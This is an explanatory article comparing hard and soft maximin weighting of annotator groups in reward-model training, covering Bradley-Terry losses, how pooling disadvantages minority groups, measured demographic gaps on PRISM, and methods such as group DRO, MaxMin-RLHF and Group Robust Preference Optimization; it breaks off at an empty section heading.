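# Soft and hard maximin across annotator groups in reward modelling

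## How a reward model learns from groups that disagree

Developers usually finish training a chatbot's language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from those marks to give any response a numerical score, and the developers then adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring responses. Annotators come from different countries, faiths and political camps, and they often want different things from a chatbot. The reward model still gives each response a single score, so the training method determines whose preferences that score follows.

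Ordinary training counts every comparison equally, so a group that supplies most of the data has most of the influence. Hard and soft maximin instead assign weight by annotator group. A group is a set of people whom the developer treats as one unit because they share a demographic trait or a country, or because a clustering of their answers puts them together. Hard maximin trains the reward model on whichever group it currently fits worst. Soft maximin gives every group some weight, with more for the groups the model fits badly.

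### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The formula turns a difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first response:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

The difference m is the margin. The model predicts 50% at a margin of zero, 73% at a margin of 1, and 88% at a margin of 2.

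Training adjusts the model to minimise the log loss, −log σ(m), where the margin m is now the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). The loss is only 0.13 when m is 2 but 2.13 when m is −2, so confident errors dominate the total. Both maximin rules operate on the group loss, L_g, which is the average of this loss over the comparisons of group g.

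The formula uses only differences between scores, so the comparisons determine the scores only up to a constant for each prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) calls two reward functions equivalent when they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, and shows that equivalent functions imply the same preferences and lead to the same fine-tuned model. This is harmless with one reward model, but it causes problems when someone trains a separate model for each group and wants to compare their scores. If group A's model scores a response at 2 and group B's model scores it at 1, this doesn't show that A likes it more, because adding 5 to every score B's model gives on that prompt would leave its predictions unchanged.

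### From scores to behaviour

In the next step the developer fine-tunes the language model, which the literature calls the policy and writes π, to earn high scores. Chasing the score without restraint tends to push the policy into odd text where the reward model is unreliable. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for leaving the reference model π_ref, the language model as it stood before this stage:

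maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets how strongly the objective penalises that difference. The best policy has a closed form in which π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). This shifts the reference model's probabilities towards high-scoring responses.

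If one response scores a point higher than another, its odds of being chosen over the other rise about sevenfold when β is 0.5 and about 22,000-fold when β is 0.1. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn for this reason that aggregation errors that look minor in the reward model can become large in the policy. A slight bias towards one group in the scores may therefore become a strong bias in the chatbot.

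Direct preference optimisation, introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It solves the closed form for the reward and uses the result, β · log(π/π_ref), as the score. The log loss is the same as in reward modelling, and a rule for weighting groups can be used with either method.

### What pooling does to a minority

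Take one pair of responses. Suppose that group g prefers the first with probability p_g and supplies a share w_g of the comparisons. If the model predicts probability q, its pooled average loss is

−[p̄ · log q + (1 − p̄) · log(1 − q)], where p̄ = Σ w_g · p_g

and the minimum lies at q = p̄. So the pooled average learns the mixture of the groups' preferences, each weighted by its share of the data, as Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, derived.

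Suppose a majority with 80% of the data prefers the first response 90% of the time, and a minority with the other 20% prefers it 10% of the time. The pooled model predicts a 74% chance that the first response is preferred. The majority's loss is then 0.41 nats and the minority's is 1.24, well above the 0.69 they would get from a model that gives each response a 50% chance. The pooled loss, which the developer watches during training, is an unremarkable 0.57. Chakraborty and colleagues prove a lower bound on the distance between the pooled reward model and one fitted to a single group. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the data shrinks.

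A reward model can also fit the pooled data perfectly but be wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size, one choosing option A 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second still matches the overall 50% exactly.

With three or more responses, pooling annotators' comparisons gives minority preferences a little more weight than majority rule does. In general, no single set of scores can reproduce the mixture of preferences on every pair. *MiCRo* (2025) therefore treats pooled data as a blend of several Bradley-Terry models, which one reward function systematically underfits. Halpern and colleagues show that, given unlimited comparisons and complete freedom in the scores, a single reward function ranks responses by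 their Borda score, the chance that a random annotator prefers the response to a random rival. This favours answers that nearly everyone finds acceptable over answers that some people love and others hate. However, many developers first reduce each comparison to a majority vote, which discards the minority's preference on that pair before training starts.

Chakraborty and colleagues measured the effect of group size. They had GPT-4 play the annotators in two groups with contrasting preferences, trained one reward model on the combined data, and varied the ratio of the groups' sizes. The numbers are the share of test comparisons that the reward model got right.

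| Majority : minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 |

Accuracy for the minority group falls below 50% as soon as the majority is twice its size. Accuracy for the majority rises by about six points at that step and not at all afterwards, so the minority's later losses benefit neither group. The total column is the mean of the other two, so it gives the groups equal weight. If the test data had followed the 10:1 ratio of the training data, the total would have been 0.689, slightly higher than with balanced groups, and would have hidden the minority's losses. The annotators are simulated, with preferences chosen to clash, and real groups overlap much more.

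### How unequally reward models fit real groups

Most measurements on real people use PRISM, a public dataset in which about 1,500 participants from 75 countries rated chatbot responses in their own conversations. In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) ran nine existing reward models on it. For each of nine demographic attributes, they computed the gap between a model's agreement with the group it fitted best and its agreement with the group it fitted worst. Depending on the model, the gap was 8 to 16 percentage points by religion, 4 to 8 by ethnicity and 3 to 8 by location. Gaps by gender and education were mostly smaller or statistically weaker.

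In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) trained a reward model on pooled PRISM data, and it reached 64% accuracy on people who were not in the training data. Guessing gets 50%, so a ten-point gap is most of the model's 14-point gain over chance. The religion figures need some discounting, however, because a gap between the highest and lowest of about ten categories, several of them tiny, will be wide by chance alone. For one of the nine models, a ten-point gap by religion was not statistically significant.

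Reward model accuracy also differs by country. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) tested one off-the-shelf reward model on PRISM users from seven countries and found accuracies from 51.6% in Mexico, barely above guessing, to 64.1% in South Africa. The order does not follow wealth or closeness to the United States, since Australia and New Zealand both came below South Africa. The paper then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each country's own data. Mexico rose to 60.9%, South Africa slipped to 61.8%, and the spread across the seven countries shrank from about 12 points to 6. This suggests the model could learn to close roughly half of the original gap given the right data. The rest may be noise, or some countries' choices may be harder to predict.

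Demographic gaps are easier to measure than to interpret. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained reward models on many overlapping subsets of another public dataset, Community Alignment, and found them much worse on unseen comparisons from people with at most a secondary education. These people did not differ from the rest in their English or in the topics they raised. However, almost all of them came from a second wave of recruitment aimed at less educated participants, so the gap may partly reflect later recruitment rather than education. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven reward models with American opinion surveys and found nearly the opposite, with the closest match to Southerners who had less formal education. The models' rankings of the groups were fairly consistent overall (a mean rank correlation of 0.67), but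 less so for education (0.42). Agreeing with a group's survey answers is evidently different from predicting its choices between chatbot responses.

Raj's data give another reason for caution. For each of 1,394 PRISM raters, he fitted a line predicting the person's ratings on a 0–100 scale from the reward model's scores. He then tested how well six traits, including age, education, region and politics, explained the differences between the lines. Only gender had a statistically significant effect after correction for multiple tests, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in how generously people rate. The test doesn't show which responses people prefer, only how they use a rating scale, but it suggests that demographic groups capture individual differences only loosely.

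When researchers define groups by the preferences themselves, the gaps are far larger than nearly all of those measured by demographic trait. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) sorted users by how common their preferences were. With ordinary Bradley-Terry training, accuracy was 87.9% for the majority and 56.7% for the minority on one benchmark, and 78.8% and 31.5% on another. These gaps of 31 and 47 points are similar to the simulated 10:1 result. A developer who protects the religion or country that the model fits worst may therefore miss most of the people whom pooled training serves badly, because they are spread across every demographic group.

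Demographic differences between annotators do affect the fine-tuned model, though. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) found that language models fine-tuned on feedback from women were less toxic than models fine-tuned on feedback from men. Reward models can also disadvantage a group by scoring text in its dialect less accurately, regardless of who the annotators are. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that reward models were about 4% less accurate on African American Language than on White Mainstream English.

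### Three places to take a minimum over groups

"Protect the worst-off group" can mean at least three different calculations, and papers with "maximin" or "worst-group" in their titles do not all use the same one.

A developer can take the worst case over training losses by calculating each group's loss under a single reward model and training the model to reduce the highest one. Oh and colleagues note that Group Robust Preference Optimization, a 2024 version of direct preference optimisation, minimises a worst-case group loss in this way.

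Alternatively, the developer trains a reward model for each group and gives each response its lowest group score, min over g of r_g(x, y). Fine-tuning then favours responses that no group dislikes.

A third option, Chakraborty and colleagues' MaxMin-RLHF algorithm, also starts from separate reward models but takes the minimum over group averages. The aim is to find the policy with the highest average value to its least satisfied group.

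Taking the minimum score for each response and taking the minimum of the groups' average scores can lead to different choices, even when every score is known. Suppose group A scores three responses at 1, 0 and 0.4, and group B scores them at 0, 1 and 0.4. The third response has the highest minimum score, 0.4. But a policy that picks between the first two at random with equal probability gives each group an average of 0.5, so it has a higher minimum average than always giving the third. Both methods also compare scores across groups, which is meaningless until a convention fixes the arbitrary constants in Bradley-Terry scores. Losses avoid this problem because they depend only on score differences within each group. However, a group's loss measures how well the model predicts that group's choices, which can differ from how well the chatbot eventually serves the group.

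In reward modelling, the choice between hard and soft maximin applies to the first calculation, which is over training losses. Much of the available evidence comes from the other two calculations, where each group already has a reward model fitted to it alone. This evidence is only indirectly relevant, because the difficulty in the first calculation is that one model cannot fit every group.

With θ for the reward model's parameters and G for the number of groups, hard maximin is

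minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

The name comes from economics, where the quantity of interest is a benefit and the aim is to maximise the minimum; with losses the signs flip. Soft maximin replaces the maximum with a smooth stand-in, the log-sum-exp:

minimise over θ: τ · log[ (1/G) · Σ exp(L_g(θ)/τ) ]

The temperature τ sets how closely soft maximin follows hard maximin. (Some papers use ζ = 1/τ.) For the earlier example's group losses of 0.41 and 1.24, hard maximin gives 1.24. Soft maximin gives 1.17 at τ = 0.1 and 0.91 at τ = 1, and as τ grows it approaches 0.82, the equal-weight average of the two losses. This average is still well above the pooled loss of 0.57, because both rules count each group once, whatever its size. Under hard maximin, a group that supplies 1% of the comparisons can therefore determine the entire training objective for as long as the model fits it worst.

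## The case for hard maximin: train on the worst-off group

Supporters of hard maximin see the power it gives a small group as an advantage. The number of comparisons a group supplies often depends on whom a contractor could recruit and at what price. Hard maximin ignores that number, so 50 annotators from one country get the same protection as 5,000 from another.

### A floor for every group

Suppose the lowest possible value of the largest group loss is 0.6 nats, and training reaches it. No group in the training data then has a loss above 0.6, and no other setting of the same reward model would bring every group's loss below 0.6. The average loss on any future mixture of these groups is also at most 0.6, because a weighted average of losses cannot exceed the largest of them. The developer doesn't need to know whether next year's users will come mainly from Brazil or from Poland for this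 limit to hold.

Hard maximin also limits how high the worst-off group's loss can be. A reward model that gives every response the same score has a loss of 0.69 on every comparison. Because that model is always an option, hard maximin's largest group loss on the training data is at most 0.69. Under the equal-weight average, a group's loss can be higher. Suppose one group prefers response A to response B 90% of the time and another does so only 30% of the time. The equal-weight average predicts 60%, which leaves the groups with losses of 0.55 and 0.80. Hard maximin predicts 50%, so both losses are 0.69. This lowers the second group's loss, but the model now gives both responses the same score.

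Hard maximin has no temperature either, so a developer has no number to tune or defend. The scale of the losses also doesn't matter, because the rule depends only on which group is worst off, not on how much worse off it is. Squaring every group's loss leaves the solution unchanged, but could change which model has the lowest average loss.

### The argument from justice

The moral argument goes back to the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing what place they would have in it, such as whether they would be rich or belong to a minority religion. Rawls argued that they would accept inequalities only where these benefit the people who have least, since any of them might be one of those people. He also objected to adding up gains and losses across people, because they have separate lives and one person's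 gain doesn't make up for another's loss.

Rawls considered such caution reasonable under three conditions: the choosers cannot estimate the odds, they care little about anything above the guaranteed minimum, and they would otherwise risk outcomes they could hardly accept. Developers often meet the first condition, because they don't know in advance who will use a model. Whether they meet the third depends on what the annotators disagree about. A chatbot that insults a user's religion does more harm than one whose answers are longer than the user likes. Rawls also meant his principle to govern how a society's main institutions distribute goods such as income and opportunity over a whole life, so its use in reward modelling is an analogy.

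The economist Amartya Sen examined Rawls's principle within social choice theory, the formal study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. Chakraborty and colleagues cite him for the egalitarian rule, under which society maximises the minimum utility of its members, and they model their training objective on it. Sen did not simply advocate maximin, but an argument in his *On Economic Inequality* (1973) helps the case for training on the worst-off group. If one person gets less well-being than another from the same income, perhaps because of a disability, maximising total well-being can mean giving that person less money, because others gain more from it. Sen held that a fair distribution gives that person more. In reward modelling, a group whose choices are hard to learn is in a similar position, since a developer can often lower the average loss faster by improving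 the fit for the easy groups.

The best-known objection to maximin is that it accepts any harm to the majority in return for the smallest gain to the worst-off. Rawls raised it himself, saying it seems odd that a billion-dollar gain for the better-off should depend on whether the poorest gain or lose a penny. The same can happen with reward models. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.20 for the majority and 0.60 for the minority, and another has 0.59 for both. Hard maximin selects the second. These losses correspond to the probabilities the models give to the responses each group chose. For the majority, that probability falls from about 82% to 55%, while for the minority it rises by about half a percentage point.

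Rawls replied that he did not intend the principle for such abstract cases. He argued that people's prospects in a real society tend to move together, so policies rarely bring huge gains to some while barely affecting the poorest. The equivalent reply for reward models is that groups share the model's parameters and much of what they want, so a better fit for one group seldom makes the fit much worse for the others. This empirical claim is most plausible where groups differ mainly in how hard their preferences are to learn, and least plausible where they want opposite things.

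Maximin also gives no reason to reduce any other group's loss once the worst-off group's loss can fall no further. Sen proposed breaking ties by comparing the second worst-off, then the third, and so on. The main training methods built on hard maximin omit this refinement.

### A game between the model and an adversary

Hard maximin is awkward to optimise directly, because the worst-fitted group can change from one training step to the next. Most methods therefore rewrite it as a game:

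minimise over θ: max over α of Σ α_g · L_g(θ), where every α_g ≥ 0 and Σ α_g = 1

One player sets the model's parameters θ to lower the weighted loss, and an adversary sets the group weights α to raise it. Against any fixed model, the adversary does best by putting all the weight on the group with the highest loss, so the game has the same solution as hard maximin.

At the solution, however, several groups often tie for worst-fitted, and the adversary spreads the weight among them. In the example with preferences of 90% and 30%, the model settles at 50%. The adversary keeps it there by putting a third of the weight on the first group and two-thirds on the second, which gives an average preference of 50%. If all the weight went to the second group, the model would move to 30% and the first group would become the worst-fitted.

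This suggests a shortcut of finding the right weights once and then running ordinary weighted training. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, proved that suitable fixed weights exist when the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped in the model's parameters. Neural network losses are not convex, and the paper gives a small counterexample in which the maximin solution has a worst-group loss of 0.6 but every choice of fixed weights gives 1.0. Even where the right weights exist, a developer has to solve the game to find them.

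### Group DRO and the need for regularisation

Sagawa and colleagues solve the game with an algorithm for group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, which aims for good results under any mixture of known groups. The algorithm starts with equal weights and repeats three steps:

1. Draw an example from a randomly chosen group g and compute its loss.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η · loss), where η is a small step size, and rescale all the weights so that they sum to one.
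3. Take a gradient step on the example, scaled by the group's weight.

The extra work adds less than 5% to training time. An earlier algorithm picked the worst group at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable under some settings.

Group DRO therefore aims to minimise the largest group loss, but it never puts all the weight on one group. A group's weight grows with the exponential of its accumulated loss, whereas soft maximin uses the exponential of its current loss divided by the temperature. If one group's loss stays Δ above another's, the ratio of their weights after t updates to each group is exp(ηtΔ). Soft maximin would give the same ratio at a temperature of 1/(ηt), so group DRO's weighting starts out even and gets closer to a hard maximum as training continues. Good results from group DRO are evidence for concentrating on badly fitted groups, but they don't show that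 a hard maximum works better than a soft one.

The experiments used three classification tasks in which a cue that works for most examples fails for a small group. In Waterbirds, the model had to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs where 95% of the birds appeared against the matching background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the model had to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and blond men were rare. In MultiNLI, the model judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" usually signalled a contradiction.

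With standard settings, group DRO helped little. Large networks reached at least 99% training accuracy even on the worst group, which left almost no loss for the group weights to act on. On new examples, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% on CelebA with or without group DRO, and it rose only from 65.7% to 66.4% on MultiNLI. The exception was Waterbirds, where it rose from 60.0% to 76.9%.

Regularisation changed this by stopping the models from fitting their training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty on large parameters to between 1,000 and 10,000 times its default. Group DRO then reached worst-group accuracy of 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA. With the same penalties, ordinary training dropped to 21.3% and 37.8%, because its accuracy fell first on the rare groups. The penalty didn't help on MultiNLI, but stopping training early raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy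 to 77.7%.

A further comparison tuned each method separately and added a third, which samples every group equally often and so minimises the equal-weight average.

| Task | Accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | Equal-weight average | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| | Average | 97.0 | 95.1 | 93.5 |
| CelebA | Worst group | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| | Average | 94.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
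| MultiNLI | Worst group | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |
| | Average | 82.8 | 81.2 | 81.4 |

Compared with ordinary training, group DRO raised the worst group's score by 11 to 41 points and lowered the average by 1.4 to 3.5 points. This supports the reply to the objection, because the gain was much larger than the loss, unlike in the example of giving up a billion dollars for a penny. On the two image tasks, though, the equal-weight average achieved most of the same gain. It failed on MultiNLI, where sampling groups equally gave a rare group too much emphasis.

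Each example in these tasks has one correct label. A photograph of a waterbird has the same label whatever the background, so a good enough model could satisfy every group at once. In reward modelling, annotators can disagree about a response, and a model that gives everyone the same score cannot then satisfy them all. The small loss in average performance may therefore not carry over to reward modelling.

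The warning about regularisation applies at least partly to reward models. When each annotator rates different conversations, as in PRISM, a large reward model could in principle memorise every group's choices, leaving worst-group training with no errors to correct. Developers often train reward models for only one or a few passes over the data, which acts as early stopping.

Sagawa and colleagues also found that group size still affects accuracy on new data. In the strongly regularised Waterbirds model, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test examples for the smallest group and by 1.0 point for the largest. They therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of examples from the group and C is a constant to tune. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. A developer who wants the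 worst-off group's results to hold for future users may therefore need to give small groups extra weight, which still means choosing a constant.

The groups don't have to be exactly right. In one CelebA test, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the sex label with a related one, for wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant traits, which made 64 groups. Accuracy for the worst of the four original groups was still 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the right groups.

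### MaxMin-RLHF: updating the policy for the least satisfied group

Chakraborty and colleagues brought the maximin rule to chatbots, motivated by their proof that one reward model cannot represent groups with different preferences. Their algorithm uses expectation-maximisation to infer who belongs to which group, without needing group labels in advance. The developer picks the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The algorithm assigns each annotator to the group whose reward model gives the highest probability to that person's choices. It then trains each reward model on its group's comparisons and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

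The second stage trains the language model. In each round, the algorithm estimates the average reward that the current policy earns from each group's reward model and finds the group with the lowest average. It then updates the policy to raise that group's reward minus the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. The selection in this stage is hard because a single group determines each update.

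In a small test, the researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue film reviews. The majority, with 80% of the preference data, liked positive reviews, and the other 20% liked short ones. Training with a single reward model produced text that was positive but long, while MaxMin-RLHF produced text that was both positive and short. This shows that the method can recover a minority preference that is lost when the data are pooled. However, the test was favourable to the method because a review can be both positive and short.

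The larger test used Tulu2-7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters. GPT-4 simulated the annotators, who formed three pairs of groups with contrasting preferences. GPT-4 also judged, from each group's point of view, whether each trained model's answer beat the original model's. The table gives these win rates in per cent, with the smaller group in the 10:1 data listed second.

| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
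|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
| One reward model, groups 1:1 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| One reward model, groups 10:1 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

MaxMin-RLHF beats the 10:1 model by 10 to 15 points for the smaller group and does slightly better for the larger group too. But the clustering started from evenly divided users, so the 1:1 row is the fairer comparison. Its advantage over that row is 8 points for one group and at most 3 for the other five. With 50 test prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. The test shows that skewed data harm the smaller group, but it is only weak evidence that maximin does better than balancing the data.

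*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film review test with smaller minorities and found that MaxMin-RLHF needs a minority share of roughly 20% before the minority's results come close to the majority's. Hard maximin ignores group size, but its reward estimates depend on it. In the first stage, each reward model learns only from its own group's comparisons, so a tiny group gets an unreliable model, and the second stage then optimises the wrong target.

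Their remedy is a reward model with one layer trained on everyone's data and a separate output for each group. Sharing a layer helps most when a group has too few comparisons to train a good reward model alone. They compared this method with MaxMin-RLHF on a variant of the film review task in which both groups value brevity. When the minority supplied 1% of the data, its average score was 0.590 with MaxMin-RLHF and 0.687 with the shared layer. At 20%, the scores were 0.673 and 0.725. A policy trained on the minority's and majority's true scores reached 0.808. On a set of school mathematics problems, the shared layer did better for minorities of up to 10%, but MaxMin-RLHF did better at 15% and 20%.

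### Group Robust Preference Optimization

MaxMin-RLHF takes the minimum over rewards, while *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) takes the maximum over the training losses of direct preference optimisation.

The algorithm closely follows group DRO. It draws groups in proportion to their size and then divides by that size, so that small groups don't fall behind. A group's weight grows with the loss it has accumulated throughout training, so a group that the model fitted badly early on keeps some extra weight even after its loss has come down.

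Ramesh and colleagues prove that for convex losses, the gap between the worst-group loss and its lowest possible value shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. Halving the gap takes up to four times as many steps. The proof covers training only the model's last layer. It applies to the average of the parameters over all the steps, but the algorithm as written returns the final parameters.

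In the synthetic tests, two groups supplied 300 comparisons in total, and the researchers varied the groups' sizes and how hard their preferences were to learn. When only the sizes differed, the method did slightly better than weighting the groups equally. Its lead was much larger when both size and difficulty differed, because equal weighting corrects only for size. A version with a squared loss had mixed results. Under one set of assumptions about the groups' preferences, it lowered the worst group's loss but chose worse responses for the worst-served group than ordinary training did.

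The test on real opinions used survey questions answered by people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question, the researchers treated a country's most popular answer as the preferred response and a random alternative as the rejected one. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, with the squared-loss version. Over five runs, the worst-group method lowered the highest loss among the countries, raised the lowest accuracy and narrowed the gap between countries.

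The algorithm raised the weights of the second and fifth groups, which the model had fitted worst before this stage. If the numbering follows the paper's list of countries, these are Egypt and Japan. They had 570 and 712 questions, while China had 309, so the method was helping countries that were hard to fit rather than countries with little data.

The weights in this test also moved slowly. With the reported settings, the squared loss starts at about 2,500 and the step size for the weights is 0.0000005. If two countries' losses differed by 100, it would take about 20,000 steps to change the ratio of their weights by a factor of 2.7. As with group DRO, the model trained on a changing mix of all the groups.

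A more serious limit on this evidence is that the prompt names the country. Each question begins with a phrase such as "Opinion of people in Japan on", so the model can learn one answer for Japan and another for Egypt. A reward model that gives every group the same score can't do this. Ramesh and colleagues prove that when the prompt identifies the group, the policy that is best for the worst-off group is the same one that ordinary training aims for, because each group can have its own ideal answers. Groups then compete only for the model's limited capacity and for emphasis during training. The experiment shows that worst-group weighting can manage that competition, but it doesn't test what happens when people who disagree must share one score.

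A policy that knows each user's type can do much better than one that doesn't. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes two equally common types of user with opposite preferences, each valuing one of two responses at 1 and the other at 0. Any fixed choice between the responses, random or not, gives an average value of 0.5. A policy that knows each user's type gives everyone 1.

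They measured the same effect with 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. For each group, they divided the value of the group's best fixed mix of coffees by the value the group actually received, so a ratio of 1 means no shortfall. The worst group's ratio was 1.25 when their algorithm treated everyone alike and 1.08 when it had access to group membership. They aim to bring every group close to its own best result, which they consider a stronger guarantee than a minimum value for the worst-off group.

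Ramesh and colleagues concede that a pure worst-case objective may be too conservative and may harm average performance. They also say that their method has no significant advantage when groups are balanced and about equally hard to learn. As a compromise they propose a mixed objective:

minimise: (1 − χ) · Σ μ_g · L_g + χ · max over g of L_g

The fixed weights μ_g sum to one, and χ ranges from 0 (a plain weighted average) to 1 (hard maximin). For the earlier group losses of 0.41 and 1.24, equal weights and χ = 0.5 give a combined loss of 1.03. Every group keeps a weight of at least (1 − χ) · μ_g, so a large loss to the majority can now outweigh a trivial gain for the minority. Hard maximin needs no tuning, but here the developer has to choose χ, and the paper leaves that choice to future work.

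Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, build on both group DRO and Group Robust Preference Optimization, but they let the adversary move the group weights only a limited distance from the groups' shares of the training data. With shares of 80% and 20% and a limit of 0.1, the worst-case weights are 70% and 30%. For the same two losses, the objective is then 0.66, compared with 0.57 for the pooled average and 1.24 for hard maximin. Their method also guards against changes in the prompts and in the preferences within each group. Tying the weights to the training shares protects the majority, but it brings back the influence of recruitment that hard maximin was supposed to remove. Under the same limit, a group that supplied 1% of the comparisons can receive at most 11% of the weight, however badly the model fits it.

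## The case for soft maximin: weight every group, the worst-off most

Under hard maximin, the adversary can put all the weight on one group even if that group's loss is only a thousandth of a nat above the next highest. Jian and Yang set a fixed limit on how far the weights can move. Soft maximin instead adds a penalty that grows as the weights become less equal, so one group gets far more weight than the rest only if its loss is far higher.

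### A penalty on unequal weights

With w for the adversary's group weights, which sum to one, and u for equal weights of 1/G, the game is

minimise over θ: max over w of [ Σ w_g · L_g(θ) − τ · KL(w ‖ u) ]

Here KL(w ‖ u) = Σ w_g · log(G · w_g). It is zero when the weights are equal and reaches log G when one group has all the weight.

For any fixed set of losses, the adversary's best weights have an exact formula. *Label Distributionally Robust Losses for Multi-class Classification* (2021) derives it for a problem in which the possible labels take the place of groups. The method is to add a multiplier η for the requirement that the weights sum to one, and then set the derivative with respect to each weight to zero:

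L_g − τ · [log(G · w_g) + 1] − η = 0

Only L_g and w_g differ from group to group in this equation, so w_g must be proportional to exp(L_g/τ):

w_g = exp(L_g/τ) / Σ_h exp(L_h/τ)

Substituting these weights back into the game removes the adversary and leaves the soft maximin objective, τ · log[ (1/G) · Σ exp(L_g/τ) ]. Its gradient is the weighted average of the groups' gradients, with the same weights. In principle, a developer can compute the current group losses, turn them into weights and take an ordinary weighted training step. Unlike group DRO, this method has no separate step size for the weights.

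*Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025) adds the penalty to stop the weights collapsing onto a single group. Khan, Cui and colleagues (2026) report an example of this collapse in *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning*. They trained a speech model to predict four random codings of the same audio and treated each coding as a group. In a snapshot from training with the penalty, the losses ran from 3.41 to 3.58 nats and the weights from 23% to 28%, which matches the formula at τ = 1. In a snapshot from training without it, the coding with the highest loss (3.35) received all the weight, even though the next highest loss was 3.31.

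They then fine-tuned the models to transcribe five languages. The average word error rate was 8.9% with equal weights and 9.1% with a hard maximum. With the penalty it was 8.4% at τ = 1 and 8.6% at both 0.5 and 1.5. The result favours smoothing, but the weights at τ = 1 were so close to equal that a half-point gain over equal weights is surprisingly large. Each coding also had its own output layer, so the models never had to give one answer for all groups, whereas a reward model must.

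In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) use a similar adversary to train language models on reasoning problems, which they group by how often the model solves them. They show that exponential weighting of this kind optimises a log-sum-exp of the group losses. Their method raised the share of problems solved within eight attempts by 9% to 13% relative to uniform weighting. Because the baseline was uniform weighting, this doesn't show that a soft maximum beats a hard one.

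### What the temperature decides

A sum of G exponentials is at least as large as its largest term and at most G times as large. Dividing by G and taking logarithms gives

max L_g − τ · log G ≤ soft maximin ≤ max L_g

As the temperature τ approaches zero, the lower limit approaches the upper one, so soft maximin becomes hard maximin. At high temperatures, the penalty pushes the weights towards equality, and the objective is roughly the equal-weight average of the group losses plus 1/(2τ) times their variance. The objective then penalises inequality between groups only mildly.

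The more groups there are, the further the objective can fall below the largest loss. At τ = 0.1 the gap is at most 0.07 nats for two groups and 0.19 for seven, but 0.43 for 75, the number of countries in PRISM. A model that guesses has a loss of only 0.69, so a developer with 75 groups needs a much lower temperature to keep the objective close to the largest loss. Some formulas leave out the factor 1/G, including the one in *Soft Maximin Aggregation of Heterogeneous Array Data* (Lund, Mogensen and Hansen, 2019), which proposed a soft maximin estimator for finding a signal shared by many recordings. Leaving it out adds τ log G to the objective, which lifts it above the largest loss but doesn't change which model is best.

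The temperature τ also determines how soft maximin trades one group's loss against another's. The ratio of two groups' weights is exp(gap/τ), where the gap is the difference between their losses. At τ = 0.1, a gap of 0.2 nats gives a ratio of about 7.4, so reducing the worse-fitted group's loss by 0.001 nats improves the objective as long as the better-fitted group's loss rises by less than about 0.0074 nats. The same gap gives a ratio of 1.2 at τ = 1 and nearly 500 million at τ = 0.01. A developer therefore can't judge a temperature without knowing how far apart the group losses usually are.

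Soft maximin avoids the objection about giving up a billion dollars for a penny because its exchange rate between groups is finite. In the earlier example, hard maximin ranked losses of 0.59 for both groups above losses of 0.20 and 0.60. Soft maximin reverses this ranking at any temperature above about 0.014.

### One pair of responses under six rules

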